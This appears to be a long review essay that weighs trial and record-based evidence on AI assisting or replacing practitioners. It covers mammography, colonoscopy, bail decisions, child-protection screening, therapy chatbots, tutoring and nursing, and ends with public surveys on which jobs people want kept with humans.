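The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). It also reports an interim analysis in which AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading by 44%.

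Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so their rate is an important test of a screening programme. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 12% from the Swedish rate of interval cancers.

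The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but much of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had not fallen, the share found at screening would still have risen to 78%. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Evidence against the second possibility is that the share rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

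The trial shows that radiologists with AI can find more cancers than two radiologists without it, while doing far less reading. It could not test for complementarity because it had no group in which AI read the scans alone. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every scan. For the same reason, the trial doesn't show that replacing them would be worse.

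A larger British trial, EDITH, will also leave that question open, because at least one radiologist will still read every scan (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). The trial began in November 2026 and is expected to enrol nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites.

### AI reading mammograms alone

A 2023 Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower came closer to testing complementarity. AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Most other evidence on AI alone comes from old scans.

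Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system on mammograms of 115,973 British women from 2015 and 2016. They counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, including those found between screenings or at the next one. The AI flagged 54.1% of these cancers, while the first radiologist or other trained reader to see the scans had flagged 43.7%. The AI would also have recalled more women for further tests, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

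The long follow-up matters because a clinic normally looks for cancer only where a reader was suspicious. If Kelly and colleagues had counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the AI would have scored 91.3%, but the count would have included only cancers that human readers had caught. A tumour that only the AI spotted would have counted as a false alarm. Follow-up reveals many of these missed cancers, though imperfectly. The AI flagged a quarter of the later interval cancers, but marked the exact location in only 58% of those. In the rest, further tests might have examined the wrong place and found nothing.

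Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second human reader with AI, and estimated that the clinics would find about 18–20% more cancers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, by Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), shows how much of such a gain can disappear once people respond to the AI. British clinics send disputed scans, and in some places all recalls, to arbitration, where other readers make the final decision. Warren and colleagues compared two human readers with one human reader plus AI on scans from 45,602 women. Pairs drawn from 22 readers decided the 8,732 cases that the two arrangements sent to arbitration.

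| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Women without cancer cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

With AI, arbitration prevented about 3,900 needless recalls but dismissed about 117 cancers that the human reader or the AI had flagged, or one cancer for every 33 needless recalls prevented. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much harm a delayed diagnosis does compared with a false alarm. Many of the dismissed cancers would have been found at the next screening.

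The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of those cases. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, which gave the arbiters a bad reason to accept a correct recall. In another 24, it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. Better explanations might have persuaded the arbiters to accept some of these recalls.

Clinics could also let AI decide only the scans it rates least suspicious. In Norwegian screening records, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that the 70% of scans with the lowest AI scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or one for every 9,500 screenings in the full set. These scans also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, but the radiologists had missed those as well.

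A Spanish study of 31,301 women tested this arrangement prospectively. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI cleared about two-thirds of scans without a radiologist, and radiologists read the rest with its help. Cancers found rose from 6.3 per 1,000 women under ordinary double reading to 7.3, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The same between-task division of labour did well in the fact-checking experiment.

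### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Trials usually treat practitioners' own ability as fixed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether it changed after doctors began using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that points these out, but continued to do some examinations without it. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

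The study was observational, and critics have raised several objections:

- *Different patients.* The patients before and after differed. One recorded difference actually works against this objection, since the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The fall also remained after adjustment for age, sex and other factors. But unrecorded differences could still explain it, and Zhou notes that it's unclear whether everyone in the later group had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI.
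- *Time spent looking.* The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. They may have hurried the examinations without AI, and that would be a loss of effort rather than skill.
- *Other measures.* Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which they find hard to square with a real loss of skill. The first of these is weak evidence against a loss, though, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. Advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but there were too few of them to rule out a substantial change.

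A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates did not change. A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors in the study found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths. Since the study did not randomise patients, the difference could also be due to which patients went to which room.

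The evidence for a loss of skill is one contested study, and the best evidence against it comes from one hospital. The question still matters because a loss would change the case for assistance in three ways.

Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points. If a clinic gained 8 points in examinations with AI but lost 6 points in those it still did without AI, it would have to use AI in more than 43% of examinations to raise its overall detection rate.

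Loss of skill would also distort later trials. If doctors in the comparison group have become less skilled through using AI elsewhere, the trial will overstate how much AI improves on doctors' original performance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may explain part of the benefit found in earlier trials.

Finally, the practitioner could lose the skills that make the pair better than the AI alone. In the earlier correlation-neglect example, a doctor with 100 cues and an AI with 110, of which they shared 44, together had an error of 41.4, compared with 47.6 for the AI alone. If the doctor loses 40 cues that the AI doesn't have, the pair's error rises to 49.1, which is worse than the AI alone. If she instead loses 40 of the cues they share, the pair's error falls to 38.1, because she has less evidence to count twice. In both cases her own error without AI rises from 50 to 62.5. An employer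 who keeps a practitioner to catch the AI's mistakes therefore has to know which skills she is losing, and whether she gets enough practice to keep those the AI lacks.

### Judges, bail and missing outcomes

In many American courts, a judge decides whether to jail an arrested person until trial. The court can learn whether the person would return for trial only if the judge releases him. This is the *missing-outcome problem*, which researchers also call the selective labels problem. Comparing an algorithm with judges on the released defendants alone would leave out everyone the judges considered most dangerous, and the judges may have known something about those people that the records don't show.

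*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York City who receive similar defendants. In a simplified example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 fail to appear in court. Strict judges release 80, and 14 fail to appear. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 whom the lenient judges released. All 90 have recorded outcomes, so the researchers can check how many of those 10 failed to appear. If 6 did, jailing the 10 would have left 80 people free and 12 failures, two fewer than under the strict judges.

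This comparison requires no guesses about jailed defendants, but it doesn't test an algorithm working alone. The algorithm only adds to the 10 people the lenient judges have already picked to jail, perhaps for good reasons that aren't in the file.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that letting the algorithm decide every case could reduce failures to appear by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without more failures to appear. These estimates rely on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. The evidence that judges made large errors doesn't depend on this assumption. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

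The study compares human judges with an algorithm, not with judges who use one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The paper also used differences in leniency between judges, but to estimate how all defendants would have behaved.

Suppose three judges receive similar defendants and release 70%, 80% and 90% of them, and that 10%, 12% and 14% of those released commit misconduct. Extending this trend suggests a rate of 16% if a judge released everybody, or 16 cases per 100 defendants. The middle judge releases 80 out of 100, of whom 9.6 commit misconduct on average. The other 6.4 expected cases would be among the 20 in jail, which gives an estimated rate of 32% for people whose behaviour nobody could observe. Researchers can make such estimates for defendants with different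 risk scores, then compare a judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. The estimates depend on the trend continuing, so they are most reliable where some judges release nearly everyone.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made more use of relevant information it lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. Meehl had asked for this kind of count, which shows how often people improve on a formula when they depart from it for what he called a "broken leg", an exceptional fact the formula leaves out.

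The result doesn't imply that courts should automate bail. A court could instead restrict overrides, or learn what the successful judges notice and teach it to the others. Reserving overrides for the best tenth of judges would be difficult, because a court needs many past cases to tell a good judge from a lucky one. Both studies also measure success by a limited set of outcomes. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he is the only carer for three children may be weighing something those outcomes don't include.

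### Child-protection hotlines

When someone reports a child at risk, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners see a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance of a later placement in foster care. The missing-outcome problem is worse here than in bail, because the agency rarely learns what happened in families it didn't visit, and a placement is a decision by the authorities rather than a direct measure of harm.

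In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied screeners' judgment without knowing what happened to the children. A technical fault had caused the software to show wrong scores for some families, so the researchers could later compare the score that screeners saw with the one they should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when the score didn't fit.

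The finding is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, although the screeners did not catch every faulty score. An automated system would have acted on all of them. The finding is weaker evidence that people can catch ordinary mistakes, because "wrong" here means different from the software's intended output, and a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions in the same county. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to Black children's families at a rate 20 percentage points higher than to white children's families. In the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm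 could not take into account.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily a better result. The screeners corrected an injustice if the algorithm scored Black families higher because neighbours and police report them more readily, but they may have left some children without help if those children really were in more danger. The records can't fully separate these possibilities, and Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear than those on disparity. The "algorithm alone" comparison is also hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide by itself.

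Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided much of this uncertainty with a field experiment. They randomised whether the workers deciding on a report could see an algorithm's risk score, then used hospital records to see which children were later injured. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency has investigated the family, so outcome data aren't missing for reports that workers decide not to pursue. Access to the score reduced injuries that led to hospital care.

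The workers achieved this by getting better at choosing which children to investigate at every level of predicted risk and, surprisingly, not by following the algorithm more closely. An analysis of their written notes suggested that they spent more of their discussion on other features of the report when they could see the score. If so, the algorithm helped by taking over one part of the assessment and leaving the workers more attention for the rest, much as the O-ring model would predict. This is the best evidence so far that AI can help practitioners in a care-based profession protect people. But the experiment randomised only access to the score, so it does not directly measure how the children would have fared if the algorithm had decided alone.

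### Trials and records compared

Randomisation can solve part of the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose a court shows the judge a risk score in a randomly chosen half of 2,000 cases.

| | Released | Released and offended | Released and didn't offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 800 | 120 | 680 |
| With the score | 820 | 115 | 705 |

A judge can err by releasing someone who offends or by jailing someone who wouldn't have offended. Nobody can count the second kind of error directly, but the two halves should contain about the same number of people who wouldn't offend. With the score, the judge released 25 more of these people, so 25 fewer were jailed needlessly. Adding the 5 fewer offences gives 30 fewer errors.

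Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* to analyse a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Showing the judge a risk score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. The second comparison is less direct, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and the study can only estimate upper and lower limits on how they would have behaved if released. The results may differ from those in New York partly because the Wisconsin score is a simple points system.

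Without randomisation, researchers can't assume that the groups they compare are alike. During the introduction of AI in German breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists had used the software. If radiologists open the software more often for certain scans, the groups will differ for reasons unrelated to its quality, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded.

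Records have an advantage where a trial would be unethical or impractical. Few courts or child-protection agencies would let software make final decisions about a random half of their cases. Researchers can run any algorithm on old cases, as Kelly and colleagues did, to find out what it would have decided, but not how people would have reacted to its decisions. For example, the estimated gain of 18–20% from replacing a second reader nearly vanished when Warren and colleagues added human arbiters.

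Results from old records can also mislead about how a system will perform now. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system silently alongside normal screening in London, with thresholds based on older scans, it would at first have recalled 11–12% of women, compared with 4–5% for the first human reader. After they raised the threshold, the AI's recall rate was still 10% at one of the two services. The software was unchanged, but the women and the scanners were different from those of 2016. A clinic that had replaced its radiologists because of the older results would have discovered the problem only once the system was making decisions about patients.

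## Trials in therapy, teaching and nursing

Screening clinics and courts use AI to help make decisions about people. Therapists, teachers and nurses make such decisions too, but they do much of their work with the person, and its success depends on how the patient or pupil responds. Randomised trials of AI now exist in all three professions. None of the main trials can test for complementarity, because none compared the practitioner alone, the AI alone and the two together.

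### Therapy chatbots

Therabot is a smartphone chatbot from Dartmouth College that uses generative AI to offer therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, the Therabot users had improved more. New Atlas reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety.

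These percentages overstate the chatbot's effect, because people tend to join a trial when they feel at their worst and many would have improved anyway. If depression scores fall from 20 to 10 with the chatbot and from 20 to 16 on the waiting list, the chatbot accounts for only 6 points of the 10-point drop.

The trial tested the AI alone, not a therapist alone or a therapist with AI, so it gives no reason to prefer assistance or replacement. It does support the claim that a chatbot is better than nothing, which matters because about three-quarters of the users had no other treatment at the time. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users trusted Therabot about as much as they would a professional, but the trial did not assign anyone to a professional for comparison.

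Later evidence on chatbots is less encouraging. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review that found a modest reduction in depressive symptoms, but the trials were too weak to show whether the AI itself was responsible. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers. Therabot started conversations with its users, but access alone may do little for people who rarely open the app.

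*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) reports a trial in which 995 distressed university students received 12 weeks of AI conversation, face-to-face group therapy with human therapists, or a place on a waiting list. According to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*, anxiety fell by 2.17 points more with AI than with group therapy, on a scale from 0 to 21, while depression outcomes were similar. But the AI's advantage over the waiting list was almost the same, 2.15 points, so group therapy seems to have reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI could replace a good therapist. The trial had no group with both a therapist and AI.

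Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), by Per Carlbring and colleagues, reports a more informative comparison, involving 263 adults with social anxiety. Most took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Four of the six groups received weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI or one of 13 therapists. Another group took the course without feedback, and the last was on a waiting list. Average scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with a therapist's. The difference between the two types of feedback could be due to chance.

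The result doesn't establish that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. If the six groups were similar in size, about 88 people received each kind. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but could easily miss a smaller one. Everyone also took the same self-help course, which may have produced much of the benefit regardless of who wrote the comments.

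A psychologist checked every AI message before it went out, so the trial formally tested a human-AI pair. But the psychologist didn't need to change anything, so the result is close to a measurement of the AI alone. The checks may still be worthwhile. Nine messages each to 88 people would be about 800 messages, and even if all of them were fine, the true rate of faulty messages could be as high as about 1 in 270. The trial did not test a therapist writing feedback with the AI's help. Its results are evidence against the claim that patients in a structured online course need feedback written by a human.

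Researchers at the company Limbic found that its AI scored higher than licensed therapists on a standard scale of therapeutic competence (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*). According to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, 227 adults each had one session by text with a plain language model, the same model plus Limbic's software, or one of six therapists. The scale rates how a session is conducted, not whether the patient recovers, and a therapist working by text can't see the patient's face.

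Limbic has also studied AI used alongside a therapist. *First Real-World Multisite Study Shows GenAI-Powered Mental Health Treatment Outperforms Standard*, a company announcement carried by Silicon Canals, covers patients in therapy with England's National Health Service, of whom 150 also used an AI app and 94 had ordinary exercises instead. Attendance was 42% higher with the app and the recovery rate 25% higher, according to ChannelBiz. These results favour AI assistance over a therapist alone, but the study was observational, so the patients who used the app may have been more motivated from the start.

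| Study | Therapist alone | AI alone | Therapist and AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Symptoms |
| University students | Group therapy | Yes | No | Symptoms |
| Stockholm University | Yes | Nearly (a psychologist checked) | No | Symptoms |
| Rollwage and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Quality of one session |
| Limbic's app alongside therapy | Yes | No | Yes | Attendance and recovery |

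The gap in the fourth column matters because a therapist might supply what the AI lacks. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports that chatbots could conduct such sessions but struggled to adapt them to individuals. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), 54 clinicians rated AI and therapist replies to invented patients about equally good, but some found the AI's replies generic and not challenging enough.

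The therapists in that study took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply. If a therapist could check and adapt an AI draft in six minutes, she could answer three times as many patients in the same time. That would be a good reason to give therapists AI drafts even if the resulting replies were no better than the AI's own. Neither Lamm and colleagues nor the Stockholm trial tested whether drafts save therapists time, though Carlbring plans to.

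### AI suggestions for peer supporters and tutors

AI can also coach the person giving help. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) recruited 300 users of TalkLife, a platform where mostly untrained people support one another. Each user wrote replies to ten existing posts. Of these users, 139 received suggested changes from software, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", which they could accept, adapt or ignore.

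A program that scores expressed empathy from 0 to 6 gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 and the unassisted ones 1.48. Human judges saw a smaller advantage, finding the assisted reply more empathic in 47% of comparisons and the unassisted one in 37%.

Scores were 34% higher with AI among people new to peer support and 13% higher among people with experience. The gap was even wider between people who said they found the task hard and those who didn't, but Sharma and colleagues asked about difficulty only at the end, when the AI's help could already have affected the answers.

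The study compared people using AI with people working alone, and had no AI-only group. It also didn't measure whether the replies made anybody feel better, since the people who had written the posts never received them. Sharma and colleagues argue that AI should only assist in such a sensitive setting because it is safer to leave the final decision to a person. That is a reasonable precaution, but their trial didn't test whether it is safer.

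Tutor CoPilot does something similar for mathematics tutors who teach by online chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button and get three suggested responses, based on how experienced teachers reason about such mistakes. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, chosen at random, and followed all the tutors' sessions with 1,013 American pupils for seven weeks. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions if their tutor had the tool and in 62% if not.

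Here too, the weakest helpers gained most. Among pupils of the tutors the company had rated lowest, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, and the gain shrank towards zero as tutors' ratings improved. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often. The tool costs about $20 per tutor a year, compared with thousands of dollars for conventional coaching.

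Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. Since having access to it raised the rate by 4, tutors must have used it in under a third of sessions. The researchers found no significant gain on the year-end mathematics test, which they had originally planned as their main outcome. The test was a poor measure of the tool's effect because most pupils moved between tutors with and without it, but whether the gains last remains unknown. Pupils in both groups felt equally strongly that their tutor cared how well they did.

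In both trials, people did better with AI assistance than alone, but neither trial shows that the human was necessary. TalkLife users who found the task hard scored 1.25 without AI and 1.74 with it, while the rest scored 1.60 and 1.79. The scores may have converged because AI filled gaps in people's skills, or because everyone passed on AI text of about the same quality. An AI-only group would help to distinguish these explanations. The second is less plausible in the tutoring trial because tutors didn't use the tool in most sessions.

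### A tutor who supervises the AI

A British trial reversed the roles, so that the AI wrote the messages and a tutor approved them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested Google's LearnLM, a language model adapted for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, came from five secondary schools. When they got a question wrong, 91 of them received a written hint and the other 74 had a chat. Each chat was randomly assigned to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a tutor.

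| Support after a mistake | Same question right at second attempt | Any later question in the unit right | First question of the next topic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the most important because it shows whether pupils could apply what they had learned to something new. The supervised AI was 5.5 percentage points ahead of the human tutors, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The LearnLM Team puts the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. The tutors were experienced, qualified teachers, so if the advantage is real, AI can improve on experts' tutoring as well as beginners'.

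The trial may understate the difference between the two kinds of chat because the same 17 tutors did both. Several said they had learned new ways of questioning pupils from LearnLM's drafts, and they could then use these methods in their own chats.

The trial did not test LearnLM without a supervisor. Tutors sent 74% of its 3,617 messages unchanged, and a later review of their edits found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. Supervision may still have helped with pace and tone. Tutors changed the pace of the conversation in 44% of their edits, or about one message in nine, because LearnLM would keep asking a pupil to reflect on an answer after the pupil had understood it and wanted to move on. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone, for instance by removing emojis that pupils found fake, and one tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before.

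These edits are the most concrete evidence of what a human adds in teaching. They suggest that LearnLM has trouble adapting to individuals, a weakness PsyPost also reported in therapy chatbots. Nobody knows how much the edits helped. Without supervision, LearnLM might have lost the pupils' attention, or the pupils might have put up with the extra questions and learned just as much.

The arrangement may also save time. Most tutors named supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, but they switched between the two kinds of chat within lessons, so the trial couldn't measure any time saved. Even if supervision adds nothing to learning, paying a tutor to supervise five chats safely could be a better use of money than paying one to conduct two.

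### Nurses' worry as data

Hospitals use early-warning systems to spot patients who are getting worse, usually from vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, but nurses often notice first. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) explain in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses frequently recognise the change by intuition rather than from routine measurements.

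A nurse who is worried about a patient might take his blood pressure at three in the morning when it isn't due until six, or add a comment to his chart. Other staff rarely look at these entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. The CONCERN system uses machine learning to find such patterns in nurses' records. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN)* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for its trial. According to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system turns the frequency and timing of nurses' checks into an hourly updated risk score that the whole care team can see.

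The trial, published in 2025, randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. AMIA, an association for medical informatics, reports that patients in the CONCERN units went home more than half a day sooner on average. These are large effects, particularly as systems based on vital signs have had mixed results. But because the trial randomised whole units, chance differences between wards could affect the results more than if it had randomised the same number of patients individually.

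CONCERN uses the nurse's own judgment as its evidence and passes it on to her colleagues, whereas a diagnostic AI forms its own estimate from the patient's data and a doctor decides how far to trust it. CONCERN's score adds little for the nurse, who already knows that she is worried, but it could be very useful to a doctor who has spent the morning on another ward.

The CONCERN trial compared nurses and doctors with and without the system, but again didn't test the AI alone. In this case no one could, because the system has no input without nurses. The case for keeping the practitioner in this task therefore doesn't depend on who is more accurate. This makes CONCERN the clearest example of AI that needs the care worker it assists. However, the trial doesn't show that AI is the best way to pass on a nurse's worry, because it had no group in which nurses could simply press a button to say they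 were worried.

The design also shows how automating one task can damage another. In the economic model described earlier, AI takes over recording the vital signs that a nurse measures. If sensors took every patient's blood pressure each hour, an unscheduled check would no longer reveal that a nurse was worried, and CONCERN would lose part of its evidence.

Correlation neglect, or treating related evidence as independent, is also a risk. When a nurse is worried about a patient, her extra checks raise the score. A doctor who hears her concern and then sees the high score may count her worry twice. The nurse may make the same mistake, taking the higher score as confirmation of her worry and checking even more often.

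### Empathy ratings and AI labels

In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of the two, and raters found the chatbots more empathic in 13. The average difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. These findings are relevant to a common argument for keeping people in care work, which is that machines can't offer empathy.

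The comparisons covered written messages, which leave out much of what a nurse or doctor does to comfort someone. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* gives the example of holding a frightened child's hand during a painful procedure. It also notes that at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. Part of the chatbots' lead may therefore reflect how little time and energy professionals have for each message.

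Labelling experiments test whether people value words less when they think a machine wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. All the replies came from AI, but participants found them more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a person had written them.

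In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin and colleagues (2024) varied both who wrote a message and who the recipient was told had written it. Messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people, who had no training in emotional support, according to USC (2024). Recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI.

The two bodies of research don't contradict each other, because the review compares the words themselves, while the label experiments measure how beliefs about the author affect people's judgments. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, describes a similar split in four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues. Participants chose a human reply over one from ChatGPT 57% to 62% of the time, but rated ChatGPT's replies higher.

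None of this research measured whether patients recovered. Sharma and colleagues defend measuring expressed empathy instead by pointing out that therapists who show more of it tend to have patients who improve more. But that correlation comes from human therapists, and the same words might not have the same effect from a machine. The label experiments come closer to measuring the value of being seen by another person, since they show that many people care who is speaking. But they can't show how much accuracy or treatment people should give up to be seen by another person.

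The Stockholm trial did test whether labels affected outcomes. Of the participants who received feedback, half were told truthfully whether a therapist or an AI had written it, and half were misled. About three-quarters of participants had expected to do better with a human, yet the label made no measurable difference to their symptoms or to how close they felt to whoever wrote the feedback. But many of them doubted the label. When asked at the end who had written to them, they leaned towards AI, even in many cases where a therapist had written the feedback. The trial therefore shows that telling patients "a human wrote this" may achieve little, but it can't show what would happen if they were sure of it.

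That doubt is also a problem when AI only assists. When Rubin and colleagues attributed a reply to a human, participants who suspected that AI had helped write it found it less empathic and supportive. A therapist who edits AI drafts may save time and write better messages, but her patients may value the messages less if they learn or guess that she used AI.

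## Surveys and laws: which decisions people want kept with people

Many people value a message less when they think AI wrote it, but that doesn't show whether they would object to AI doing a therapist's or a teacher's whole job. Surveys have addressed this more directly, and some legislators have already written rules that keep certain decisions with people. People who object because AI makes mistakes should object less as it improves, but better AI won't change the minds of those who think a machine shouldn't do the work at all.

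### Objections that fade and objections that don't

Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate the two kinds of objection in *Performance or Principle* (2025), a survey of 2,357 American adults. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining AI that does the job better than people and costs less. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

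Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the imagined AI. But they still opposed automating 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, because they found it repugnant, according to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). On a scale from 1 to 7, repugnance was 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, compared with 2.17 for file clerks. Administrative law judges scored 5.62, which fits the argument that people want someone to answer for a serious decision. Athletes scored 5.52, so care and accountability can't be the only sources of repugnance.

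The public would not automate the remaining 30% or so of occupations even with better AI, but does not consider them categorically off-limits. People may worry about jobs in these occupations, or they may be unsure.

Some of the apparently principled objections could also be doubts about performance. Someone asked to imagine an AI that looks after toddlers better than a nursery worker may still picture one that fails to notice a child choking. The scores for individual occupations are rough because the survey collected only about 25 ratings for each, or 23,570 in total. That is enough to distinguish childcare from filing but not to rank clergy above childcare workers.

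Friis and Riley found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White people and women. Protecting these jobs from AI could therefore increase economic and racial inequality while reducing gender inequality. The pattern holds only on average. Childcare, for example, is poorly paid but ranks near the top of the occupations where people find using AI repugnant.

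### What workers want to hand over

A therapist who opposes AI replacing her colleagues may still want it to write her notes. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, therefore asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about individual tasks from their own jobs. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 tasks that people do on a computer, so it excluded physical work such as washing a patient.

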